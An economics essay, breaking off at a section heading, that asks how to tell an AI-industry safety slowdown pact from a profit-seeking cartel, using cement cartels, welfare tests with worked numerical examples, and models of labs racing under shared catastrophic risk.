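# Safety Pacts and Cartels: Telling the Correction of Shared Risk from the Extraction of Profit

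## How safety pacts and cartels resemble each other

Cartels and safety pacts are both agreements among competitors to restrict what they do. A cartel limits output or rivalry to raise its members' joint profit, while a safety pact limits output, speed or methods to reduce a danger. The two can look alike because each member promises to do less than it would in open competition, on condition that its rivals do less as well. Cement makers exchange this promise when they agree to run their kilns below capacity, as do AI companies when they agree to develop new models more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Within a week four subscribers had sued the companies over what they called an illegal deal, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit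 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Legal definitions of a cartel can be wide enough to cover both safety pacts and profit-seeking cartels. India's Competition Act, as published by India Code, includes any association of producers or service providers who agree to limit or control production, sale or price. The definition doesn't mention purpose, so an agreement to hold back a dangerous AI model fits its wording about as well as an agreement to hold back cement.

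### What a cartel costs buyers

Suppose a bag of cement costs 6 to make, in any currency, and competition keeps the price close to that. A builder willing to pay 10 gains 4. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. If the makers then agree to restrict output, the price rises, say to 9. The builder still buys, but 3 of his 4 now goes to the maker as rent, which is income above what a supplier needs to keep supplying. Another builder, who would have paid 8, no longer buys. He loses a gain of 2, which nobody else receives because the bag is never made. Losses like his make up the cartel's deadweight loss.

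India's competition authority found in a first order that the country's cement makers had deliberately left capacity idle to cut supply and raise prices, according to Competition Policy International's *CCI hands down record fine of $1.1 billion for cement cartel* (2012). A second order replaced the first in 2016. India's Ministry of Corporate Affairs, in *Anti-Cartelization* (2017), listed the penalties, which total about 63 billion rupees for ten companies and their trade association, and noted that the companies had challenged them.

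It is less certain how far real cartels raise prices. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of empirical studies. Most reported higher prices once a cartel had formed, but very few found prices as high as a single monopolist would have set. The review also found effects on investment and innovation, which matter more for AI. An agreement about speed can hurt buyers without raising the price, because subscribers pay the same fee but wait longer for a better model.

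### When less output is an improvement

Leaving the second builder without a bag of cement was a loss because he valued it at 8 and it cost 6 to make. That holds only if the 6 covers every cost. Cement kilns burn coal, and the smoke drifts over people who neither buy nor sell cement. Economists call this an externality, a real cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who has no say in it and neither pays nor receives anything for it. If the smoke from each bag does 3 of damage, the bag really costs 9, which is more than the builder's 8, so it is better if nobody makes it. The restriction and the price of 9 are the same as before, but leaving the bag unmade now avoids a loss instead of causing one.

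Competition will not produce that saving by itself. Rivals push the price down to 6, which covers their own costs but not the harm from the smoke, and at that price the second builder buys. A maker who charged 9 to protect the neighbours would lose the sale to another maker. In this sense, competitive markets make too much of a harmful product.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They pointed out that a major AI failure could hurt many people who had never bought the system, and that the damage might exceed what the company or its insurer could pay. Even a company with no competitors therefore has too little reason to spend on safety. Competition weakens the incentive further. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its position by moving time and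 money from safety to speed. Its rivals then cut their own safety work to catch up. They finish in roughly the same order as if nobody had cut anything, but with riskier products. At the extreme, the companies give up so much safety that even winning is barely worth it.

This argument assumes a real advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues granted that latecomers in many industries learn from the leader's research and overtake it. They also considered the objection that drug companies care about speed too, yet do not seem to race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and the market already make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. Racing is therefore dangerous where those pressures are weak, as Askell and colleagues argued they were for AI.

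Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list the mismatch between private incentives and public risk as a market failure, a diagnosis that has become fairly standard. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Governments face a similar trade-off when they suspect that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

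### The same game

A race of this sort is a collective action problem. Everyone in the group would do better if all of them held back, yet each expects to do better by pressing ahead. Askell and colleagues set it out as a table of payoffs, and from one company's side it looks like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | a | b |
| **Company presses ahead** | c | d |

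Mutual restraint beats mutual racing, so a is larger than d. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back pays only when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

In the strict version of the problem, the prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a and d is larger than b, so no value of p satisfies the inequality. Even a company that fully trusts its rival will press ahead unless the payoffs change. Askell and colleagues name several ways to make cooperation more likely, including increasing the gain from mutual restraint, reducing the loss to a company that holds back alone, and reducing the reward for cheating.

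In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing alone. Their statement is good evidence that the labs face a collective action problem, but much weaker evidence that the public would gain if the labs solved it.

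Cement makers in a price war could sign the same statement. In the table, a would be a firm's share of the cartel's profit, c what it earns by secretly selling more than its quota, and d what it earns after everyone has cut prices. No single maker can afford to raise its price, but all of them would like prices to rise together. Levenstein and Suslow describe a cartel as a group of firms trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues saw the parallel, writing that a price war is a collective action problem with mostly good effects for consumers and that antitrust law exists to preserve that kind of competition. More elaborate diagnoses also fail to distinguish the two cases. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, gives five conditions for a coordination failure and finds all of them in AI development. Cement makers cutting each other's prices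 would seem to meet all five as well.

The table is incomplete because it has entries only for the companies, not for builders or the people who live downwind of the kilns.

The fact that a pact benefits its members is weak evidence that it is a cartel, because competitors have no reason of their own to sign an agreement that leaves them worse off. If racing harmed only the public and the racers were content, they would have no collective action problem to solve through a voluntary pact, and someone else would have to impose the restraint. A safety pact therefore benefits its members in some way, if only by sparing them a disaster that would harm them too.

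### The same machinery

An agreement that each member would like to break needs something to hold it together. Levenstein and Suslow group a cartel's problems into coordination, cheating and entry. Members have to agree on terms, catch and deter those who break them, and keep newcomers from taking the business the members have given up.

The South African cement industry went through most of this. According to UNCTAD's *Summary of Cement Cross Border Cartel in SACU*, the producers divided the market by productive capacity and assigned one another territories. In 1996 one producer, PPC, took more than its share, and a price war followed. Two years later the producers went back to their historic shares, but they no longer trusted each other, so they began sending detailed monthly sales figures to an audit firm, which returned the totals. Each producer could then work out its own share and see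 whether the others were keeping to the deal. PPC later applied for immunity, and two of the other three producers settled and paid penalties. The tribunal dismissed the case against the fourth for lack of evidence that it had attended the meeting that ended the price war.

A little arithmetic shows why they went to the trouble. Take a cartel of n equal firms, using the condition that Levenstein and Suslow give. A firm that cheats captures the whole monopoly profit for one period and nothing after that, because the others retaliate. A loyal firm collects one nth of that profit in every period. If firms value money one period ahead at a fraction δ of money now, loyalty pays when

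1 / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, four firms need at least 0.75, and ten need at least 0.9. A period is the time the other firms take to notice a breach and respond. Monthly figures shorten this period, which brings δ closer to 1 and makes the agreement easier to keep.

A safety pact needs inspection and penalties, just as a cartel does. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation: Responsible Care, in the American chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. An AI slowdown without inspection or penalties would be a weak safety pact, and adding them would make it look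 more like the cement cartel. But penalties would work less well on AI labs than on cement makers if the first lab to reach some capability wins permanently, because there would be no later round in which to punish it. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would push the race towards this situation. That makes a slowdown harder to sustain than a cement quota, though it doesn't affect whether the slowdown is worth sustaining.

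Firms that stay out can undermine both cartels and safety pacts. Entry is one of the most frequent causes of cartel failure in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, and cartel members sometimes try to prevent it. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Supply and distribution of cement in Corsica* (2007) announced a €25 million fine on the manufacturers Lafarge and Vicat and their distributors, who had agreed to keep the island's supply for themselves and to hinder imports, particularly from Greece and Italy. Axios reported that American AI companies worry that China would take the lead if only the American side slowed down. If a rival outside a safety pact keeps racing, much of the danger remains, so the members have a genuine safety reason to want that rival bound, though they would also have a commercial one.

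Secrecy is not a reliable sign of a cartel. Price-fixers tend to meet in private, and AI executives have argued in public for slowing down, but the South African producers colluded with the government's authorization from the 1940s until 1995, and went underground only when the law changed and their exemption ended. The way members talk is no more reliable. Askell and colleagues put trust between developers first among the conditions for cooperation on safety. In a British concrete cartel whose meetings the competition regulator, the CMA, secretly recorded, one member had described the aim as a "new era of trust", and another credited the year's profits to everyone's patience.

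A limit that reduces pollution can also raise prices, as one seems to have done in China's cement industry. Since 2014 Chinese authorities have ordered kilns across much of the north to stop making clinker, the burnt material that mills grind into cement, during the winter heating season. The original proposal aimed to clean the air and ease an imbalance between supply and demand. *Air Pollution Control* (2021) compared cities with and without the shutdowns, before and after they began, and for pollution also compared the shutdown months with the rest of the year. It estimated that nitrogen dioxide fell by about 10 percent and sulphur dioxide by about 2 percent, while annual sale prices rose by about 10 percent.

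This shutdown was not a cartel, because the government ordered it. But if the makers had agreed on the same shutdown among themselves and kept to it, air quality and the price should have changed in much the same way. To the extent that the limit on output pushed the price above cost, the makers earned a scarcity rent, whatever the reason for the limit. Similarly, the Indian kilns that stood idle to keep prices up burned no coal during that time.

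A single limit can both reduce a harm and raise a price, and the text of an agreement does not show which effect is larger. Finding out requires looking at how the agreement affects its members and outsiders, meaning everyone else it affects: customers, would-be entrants and the public exposed to the harm. Counting those gains and losses might distinguish a safety pact from a cartel where the form of the agreement cannot.

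## The welfare test, with a worked example

Every gain or loss in such a count is a change from a baseline, namely what the competitors would do if they had no pact. Let M be the change in the members' combined payoff, B the change in consumer surplus, E the change in what would-be entrants earn, and H the reduction in harm to the public. All four are in money, and any of them can be negative. The test then has two versions:

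- Total-welfare version: the pact passes if M + B + E + H > 0.
- Outsider version: the pact passes if B + E + H ≥ 0.

The two versions differ only in M. M is normally positive for a pact that competitors join willingly, so a pact of this kind that leaves outsiders no worse off will normally pass both versions. But a pact can pass the total-welfare version even if outsiders lose heavily, as long as the members gain more.

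H needs a boundary, or members could put any inconvenience into it. The usual boundary comes from the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou, whose books of 1912 and 1920 established external effects as a part of economics, according to Medema (2020). In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou counted harms to third parties that are not charged for, such as the damage when rabbits from a game preserve overrun a neighbour's land or cars wear out public roads. He refused to count what the owners of old plant lose when someone finds a cheaper way to make the same thing, because, he argued, buyers gain whatever those owners lose through the lower price. In the notation above, a price war takes from M what it adds to B, and the two cancel. Smoke damage belongs in H because no matching gain cancels it.

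### One market, four outcomes

Suppose demand follows price = a − Q, where Q is the number of units sold. The most eager buyer would pay almost a, and makers have to lower the price by 1 to sell each additional unit. Each unit costs c to make. Let a − c = 100, so the first unit is worth about 100 more than it costs and the hundredth is worth no more than it costs. Each unit also causes 30 of harm to the public. No new firms are waiting to enter the market, so E is zero throughout.

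At any quantity Q, and with no change in how the firms make the product, three amounts settle the matter:

- consumer surplus = Q²/2, because the buyers' gains form a triangle Q wide and Q high
- members' rent = (100 − Q) × Q, the margin over cost on every unit sold
- harm = 30 × Q

Under competition the price falls to c and buyers take 100 units. They gain 5,000, the public suffers 3,000 of harm, and the firms just cover their costs. Total welfare is 2,000, all of it going to outsiders.

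If only quantity can be limited, total welfare is highest at 70 units, because the seventieth is the last unit worth at least 30 more than it costs to make. The price must rise to c + 30 to cut purchases from 100 units to 70. Consumer surplus falls to 2,450 and harm to 2,100. The members collect 30 on each of the 70 units, a scarcity rent of 2,100. Total welfare rises to 2,450, but outsiders get only 350 of it.

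A cartel that ignores the harm maximizes its profit, (100 − Q) × Q, by selling 50 units at a price of c + 50. It earns 2,500, buyers gain 1,250, and the public suffers 1,500 in harm, so total welfare is 2,250. Outsiders (buyers and the public) lose 250 on net, so as a group they would be better off if the product did not exist.

Finally, suppose the firms agree on a safety standard. Each fits a device that costs 10 a unit and removes the harm completely, and they still compete on price. The price settles at c + 10, buyers take 90 units, and consumer surplus is 4,050. Total welfare is also 4,050, because there is no harm and no rent.

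| | Units | Price above c | Consumer surplus | Harm | Members' rent | Total welfare | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Ideal limit** | 70 | 30 | 2,450 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,450 | 350 |
| **Cartel** | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,250 | −250 |
| **Safety standard** | 90 | 10 | 4,050 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

Compared with competition, the standard easily passes both versions of the welfare test. The ideal limit and the cartel pass the total-welfare version but fail the outsider version. It may seem odd that the cartel, an agreement made purely for profit, passes any welfare test.

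### How a cartel can beat competition

When the cartel cuts output from 100 units to 50, buyers go without 50 units that were worth between 0 and 50 more than they cost, or 25 on average, for a total loss of 1,250. The public avoids 30 of harm on each of those units, a gain of 1,500. The cut raises total welfare by 250 because the harm avoided per unit is greater than the average net value lost.

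The rule is general for a market of this shape. Write m for a − c and h for the harm per unit. The cartel halves output, which destroys m²/8 of value and prevents hm/2 of harm, so it beats competition whenever

h > m/4.

A cartel that cares only about profit does less damage overall than open competition if the harm per unit exceeds a quarter of the gap between the most any buyer would pay and the unit cost. If the harm exceeds half of that gap, even the cartel produces too much.

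*Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) credits the economist James Buchanan with noticing this first, in 1969. Competitors make too much of a harmful product and monopolists make too little of an ordinary one, so when a monopolist sells a harmful product, the two errors push output in opposite directions. Buchanan's main point was that taxing a polluting monopolist for the full harm can make matters worse. In the example, a tax of 30 a unit cuts competitive output from 100 units to the ideal 70, but it also cuts the cartel's output from 50 units to 35. Total welfare under the cartel then falls from 2,250 to about 1,838, which is lower than under unrestrained competition.

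Asker and colleagues applied Buchanan's idea to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and their calculation follows the total-welfare version. They compared the climate damage that OPEC's market power prevented with the waste it caused. They deliberately left out its effect on consumers and the money that oil-buying countries transferred to producers. The outsider version would need to count both.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any limit on quantity, whoever sets it. Cutting output from 100 to Q removes 100 − Q units, worth (100 − Q)/2 above cost on average, so the limit passes the total-welfare version if

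h > (100 − Q)/2.

Outsiders bear an additional loss, because they pay 100 − Q more for each of the Q units they still buy. Spread over the units removed, this comes to Q apiece. The limit therefore passes the outsider version only if

h ≥ (100 + Q)/2.

The thresholds are 15 and 85 for the limit of 70, and 25 and 75 for the cartel. The two versions give different results when the harm is between the thresholds, and that range covers most of the values one might expect. If the harm is below 50, no limit on quantity can pass the outsider version while the members keep the rent, and a complete ban would fail too.

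Moving from 100 units to 70 creates 450 of value, which gives some force to the objection that a test must be bad if it rejects the ideal limit. But outsiders lose 1,650 so that members can gain 2,100, and the example contains a cheaper way to deal with the harm, so someone applying the outsider version would be right to make the members look for it. If there is no such alternative, the choice between the versions depends on whether a gain to shareholders can make up for a loss to everybody else, which is more a legal and political question than an arithmetical one.

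A single pact can both correct a harm and extract profit, and the two effects can be measured separately. The ideal limit avoids 900 of harm, but buyers lose 450 of value on the units no longer sold, so the correction is worth 450. The members also extract 2,100 in rent. The cartel makes the same 30-unit cut, which raises total welfare by 450, and then cuts another 20 units, which lowers total welfare by 200 and adds 400 to the members' rent. Members profit and harm falls under both agreements, so a regulator who checked only one of these facts could not tell the agreements apart.

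### Who keeps the scarcity rent

The firms would collect their 2,100 under the ideal limit even if scientists who cared only about safety had set it. A government could reach the same 70 units with the tax Pigou recommended, one equal to the harm. Buyers would still pay c + 30 and the public would still suffer 2,100 of harm, but the treasury would collect the 2,100 that had gone to the firms. If it returned that money to the public, outsiders would have 350 + 2,100 = 2,450, which is more than they had under competition, so the restriction would pass the outsider version of the test.

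Selling the right to produce has a similar effect. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) note in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that tradeable pollution permits work like a tax if the government auctions them and everyone has perfect information. Firms keep the rent if they receive the permits free, based on what they already emit. American governments had nearly always given the permits away.

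James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed an explanation for such choices in 1975. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, they argued that regulated firms prefer direct limits on quantity to taxes and can press that preference on politicians. The preference makes sense in the example, where a quota of 70 is worth 2,100 to the firms and a tax of 30 is worth nothing. Buchanan and Tullock's account of the politics is less developed, and Keohane and colleagues object that they worked out what industry wants and then assumed that industry gets it. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, also found a mistake in the article's separate discussion of how two consumers would rank a quota and a tax, but it does not affect the point about firms' rents.

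American peanut quotas, together with import restrictions and price supports, moved an average of $255 million a year from consumers to producers between 1982 and 1987, with a deadweight loss of $34 million, according to figures that Keohane and colleagues cite. The total-welfare version of the test would count only the $34 million as a loss. Each consumer lost about $1.23 a year and each farmer gained $11,100, so farmers had a strong reason to defend the programme and consumers had little reason to fight it. Subscribers to an AI service might likewise have little reason to fight a pact that added a small amount to each monthly bill.

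Extracting rent can also reduce total welfare, which the worked example misses by treating rent as a pure transfer. Fullerton and Metcalf (2001), in *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions*, point out that privately retained scarcity rents raise prices and so reduce what a wage can buy. In an economy that already taxes work, this discourages work further. They show that taxes, and certain regulations that raise no revenue, can provide the same environmental protection without that loss.

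A limit on quantity doesn't always raise the profits of the firms it binds. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, an economics textbook, describes banana plantations whose pesticide run-off harms fishermen. A cap that cuts output from 80,000 tons to the efficient 38,000 lowers the plantations' profits, because the price stays at $400 a ton and they lose the margin on the bananas they no longer grow. The members of a pact collect a scarcity rent only if their restraint raises the price. If customers can switch to close substitutes from firms outside the pact, members will collect little rent, though those firms may also cause much of the harm the pact was meant to prevent.

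The choice of method can therefore be evidence of purpose. Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that if American quotas on imported oil had been meant to secure domestic supplies in wartime, as their defenders claimed, a tariff would have been more economical. Competitors can't tax one another's customers, but they could pay the rent from a limit into a public fund or choose a standard that creates no rent. Members who could do either but insist on restricting output and keeping the rent should have to explain why.

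In the example, the safety standard is worth 4,050 to outsiders and nothing to the firms, while the ideal limit is worth 2,100 to the firms. Firms that bear none of the harm would therefore prefer the limit to the standard, and a cartel to both. Their choice can change if they also care about the harm, as firms that fear a disaster of their own would.

If members adopted the standard and also agreed on prices, they would sell 45 units at c + 55. Total welfare would be about 3,038, of which outsiders would have about 1,013. The package comfortably passes the total-welfare version of the test because the standard's benefit far outweighs the damage from the price agreement. Comparing the whole package with competition therefore doesn't reveal that damage. Each restriction needs its own comparison, with the rest of the pact left in place. European competition law does something close to this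 when it requires a restriction to be indispensable to the benefit claimed for it.

### Harm that does not follow output

The example assumes that harm is proportional to output, which is convenient but often false. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott argued that Pigou and later writers were mistaken, except under rather restrictive conditions, to place the corrective tax on a factory's product when the smoke does the damage. A tax on each unit sold gives the factory no reason to burn cleaner fuel. The safety standard does so much better than the ideal limit on quantity because it reduces the harm directly. Whenever the device costs less per unit than the harm it removes, the standard produces more total welfare than any limit on quantity.

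The assumption that harm grows with sales matters a great deal for AI. Some harms, such as fraud by users, may grow with the number of people using a model. But a danger that arises during training, or as soon as the model is released, may hardly depend on the number of subscribers. Suppose the harm is a fixed 3,000 whether the firms sell 100 units or 50. Competition still yields 2,000. The cartel now yields 1,250 + 2,500 − 3,000 = 750 and leaves outsiders with −1,750, so it fails both versions of the test. The quarter rule no longer applies, because restricting sales no longer reduces the harm.

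### Unknown costs and unequal firms

The harm per unit is also known in the example, but in reality it is usually an estimate. The limit of 70 units passes the total-welfare version of the test only if the true harm is above 15. If the harm is 10, total welfare is 3,850 with the limit and 4,000 without it. A standard can fail in a similar way, because the device is better than doing nothing only if it costs less than about 37 a unit. At 40 a unit, total welfare would be 1,800. The firms probably know more about these numbers than anyone else, and under a quantity limit they gain if others overestimate the harm.

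Mistakes about demand affect a quota and a tax differently. If a − c is really 120, the ideal quantity is 90 units. A tax of 30 would lead the market to produce that quantity even if nobody knew the true figure, whereas a quota of 70 would be too tight and would waste 200. The tax does better here because each unit in the example does the same harm. If harm rose steeply beyond some quantity, a firm ceiling could be safer, since output might exceed that quantity under a tax. More generally, according to Keohane and colleagues, the better instrument depends on how steeply the costs and benefits of control change with the amount of control.

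The example also simplifies by assuming that firms are identical. Quotas often follow historic shares, as they did among South Africa's cement producers, and this can keep inefficient firms in business. Suppose that competition would have left production to firms with a cost of c per unit, but the pact reserves 20 of its 70 units for members whose cost is c + 20. The extra cost of those units is 400, which nearly cancels the 450 that the limit was supposed to gain. Members could avoid this waste by trading their quotas.

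Firms can also differ in the harm they do. Asker and colleagues found that OPEC holds back oil that is cheap to extract and relatively clean, and that dirtier fields elsewhere fill part of the gap. From extraction to combustion, a barrel from Saudi Arabia causes around 0.54 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 0.63 tons for one from Canada. Most of these emissions come from burning the fuel, and they are much the same wherever the oil comes from, so producing less oil still reduced total emissions despite the dirtier mix. Hart (2022) shows that this result need not hold over the long run, since market power in oil may encourage people to extract coal that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. For a safety pact, the equivalent danger is that careful firms hold back and careless ones take their customers, which could make H negative.

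### A limit on speed

The largest difference between the example and an AI slowdown is that the example limits how much firms sell, while a slowdown limits how soon they develop or release something. Economists have studied a similar problem in mining, where the total is fixed and only the timing is open. Solow (1974), in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish edition of a lecture on exhaustible resources, remarked that a monopolist will generally exhaust a mine more slowly than competitors would, which helps anyone who wants resources to last longer than they would under competition.

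Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that monopoly slows extraction only in some circumstances. A monopolist in ordinary goods raises profit by selling less in total, but a mine owner will eventually sell everything in the mine and can only change the timing. If extraction costs nothing and buyers' sensitivity to price stays constant, the monopolist gains nothing by changing the timing and extracts at the competitive rate. If buyers become more sensitive to price over time, perhaps because substitutes appear, the monopolist extracts more slowly. If they become less sensitive, it would prefer to extract faster. A cartel seeking profit therefore may not choose to delay extraction, and if it does, it may not delay by the right amount.

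Postponing harm is also worth much less than preventing it. If the competitive market in the example happens only once and a pact delays all of it by a year, discounting at 5 percent a year reduces the harm of 3,000 by about 143 and the buyers' gain of 5,000 by about 238. Total welfare falls from 2,000 to about 1,905. A delay that changes nothing else fails both versions of the test.

The result reverses if safety research during the year's delay reduces the harm per unit enough. The pact breaks even if the harm falls from 30 to 29, and any larger reduction makes it a net benefit. On these figures, the reduction needed to justify a slowdown is small, though the interest rate understates the loss to buyers who cannot wait, such as a patient who needs a new drug this year. The case for a pact on speed therefore depends mostly on what its members and others do with the time.

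Such a pact can also reward its members without raising prices. Suppose the year's delay leaves the harm at 30 but saves the firms 150 in hurried or duplicated research. Total welfare is then about 2,055, so the pact passes the total-welfare version of the test, but it fails the outsider version because outsiders have only 1,905. Unlike a scarcity rent, the 150 is a real saving that nobody else has paid for. It would appear in the members' research budgets but not in the price of the product.

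## Which harms of racing a pact can claim to correct

A lab that releases a model a month early can take customers from its rivals and, if the hurried model is dangerous, expose them and the public to the risk of an accident they did nothing to cause. The loss of customers is a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches the rivals only through prices or sales and is mostly offset by gains to others. The danger is a real externality, like the smoke from the cement kilns.

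Suppose a harmless early release would earn a lab 100, of which 80 comes from subscribers who leave a rival and 20 from people who had no subscription before. Hurrying costs the lab 30, and customers gain 60 from having the better model sooner. The lab comes out 70 ahead, so it releases early. But the labs as a group lose 10, because the 80 only moves from one lab to another and the remaining 20 doesn't cover the cost of hurrying. An agreement to wait the extra month would save the labs that 10, but customers would lose the 60, so it fails both versions of the welfare test.

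Economists call the 80 business stealing. A pact that corrects only business stealing is a cartel, even if its members never discuss prices.

Now suppose that hurrying also risks an accident, with expected damage of 10 to the lab itself, 10 to its rival and 90 to the public. The lab still comes out 60 ahead, so it still hurries. An agreement to wait now saves the labs 30, and the public gains more than the customers lose. If the expected damage to the public is only 10, the labs save the same 30, but the agreement fails both versions of the test.

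| Effect of agreeing to wait | Members | Customers | Public | Outsiders together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No danger** | 10 | −60 | 0 | −60 | −50 |
| **Danger, 10 of it to the public** | 30 | −60 | 10 | −50 | −20 |
| **Danger, 90 of it to the public** | 30 | −60 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The labs want the pact equally in both dangerous cases. The danger to rivals is a real harm, but the benefit of removing it goes to the pact's members. Only the damage the public avoids can make up for what customers lose.

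### What innovators don't keep

The 60 that customers gain from an early release is easy to overlook because it never appears in a lab's accounts. Customers gain much more from most innovations than the innovator does in profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations over the postwar period, or about 1 for every 44 that went to everyone else, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest of his paper. Their share started at about 7 percent and shrank over time.

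A company that keeps only 2% of the value it creates has too little reason to innovate quickly. Business stealing, the prospect of winning sales that rivals would have made, partly makes up for this. In an ordinary industry, a race may therefore bring innovation closer to the speed that is best for the public. If phone makers agreed to release new models only every three years, they would save a great deal on research, but their customers would probably lose far more.

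The 2.2 percent is an average over most of an economy and half a century, and an AI lab that pulled far ahead might keep much more. Investors may also expect it to. In an example from Nordhaus, "new economy" companies would have had to keep 90 percent of the value they created to justify the roughly $6 trillion they gained in market value between 1995 and 2000. Labs hoping for a share like that would race harder for the same technology.

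### Why shared danger may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that a danger to the racers themselves may not slow them down. In its model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and second place is worth almost nothing. Each player compares going first with letting the other go first. A catastrophe would ruin both of them whoever caused it, so the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse gives neither player a reason to wait, and only widens the range of conditions in which both would deploy at an expected loss.

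Even a player who fully accounts for its own ruin deploys too early, because it ignores the equal loss it imposes on the other. If each player loses D in a catastrophe, the two together lose 2D, in addition to any loss to the public. This result assumes that a race is already under way and that each player takes the other's acceleration as given. Tan notes a more hopeful result from an earlier model of the choice before a race begins, in which restraint becomes stable once the loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

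### Three hurdles for a month of delay

Business stealing and shared danger both make labs go faster than they would jointly choose. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each contributes. His model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it.

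With some of Gan's symbols changed to avoid a clash with the welfare test, a lab's payoff is

S × e^(−rT) × (W + pG).

Here S is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, T is the number of months the lab takes, and r is the monthly discount rate. W is what the lab will be worth without the prize, G is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Going faster reduces T and raises p, but normally lowers S because it leaves less time for safety research.

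Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes one month longer. When V is 1 percent, the extra month raises S by about 1 percent of its value. With N labs in the industry, each responsible for one Nth of the hazard, there are three hurdles that V might have to clear:

- Under a common rule, all the labs wait together. They receive the whole safety benefit, V, and lose r because their profits arrive a month later. Nobody's odds of winning the prize change, so the month is worthwhile if V ≥ r.
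- A lab that decides alone, with no contest for the prize, reduces only its own part of the hazard. It gains V/N and loses r, so it waits if V ≥ Nr.
- A lab in a race also loses ground in the contest, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. It therefore waits only if V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A lead matters more when κ is higher, because each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. The prize's share of everything the labs have at stake is π, or G/(G + NW). Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals then wins the prize 55 percent of the time, up from a third with no lead. The hurdles are 0.25 percent a month for the common rule, 0.75 percent without the contest and about 8.3 percent in the race.

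A racing lab therefore refuses months of delay whose benefit would be 33 times the loss to the labs as a group. The table gives the results, including those for a case in which each lab counts all the hazard it causes but still competes for the prize. The 37 months in that case follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
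|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest, but labs count all the hazard they cause** | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. This choice partly explains the contest's large role.

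The contest's share of the harm also depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If labs first start counting all the hazard they cause, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize.

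Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle for racing labs is then 1.7 percent a month, and the common rule lowers the probability to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of this smaller gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, for an average of 44 percent. If the probability at full speed were below about 12 percent, labs would race at least as hard as Gan assumed even without a prize. The share of the danger that comes from business stealing therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is, which experts dispute.

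In Gan's model, as in the earlier example of a year's delay, waiting helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, a slower pace would only prolong the public's exposure to existing systems, and a racing lab would not choose it, nor would a common rule require it.

### A pace chosen for the labs
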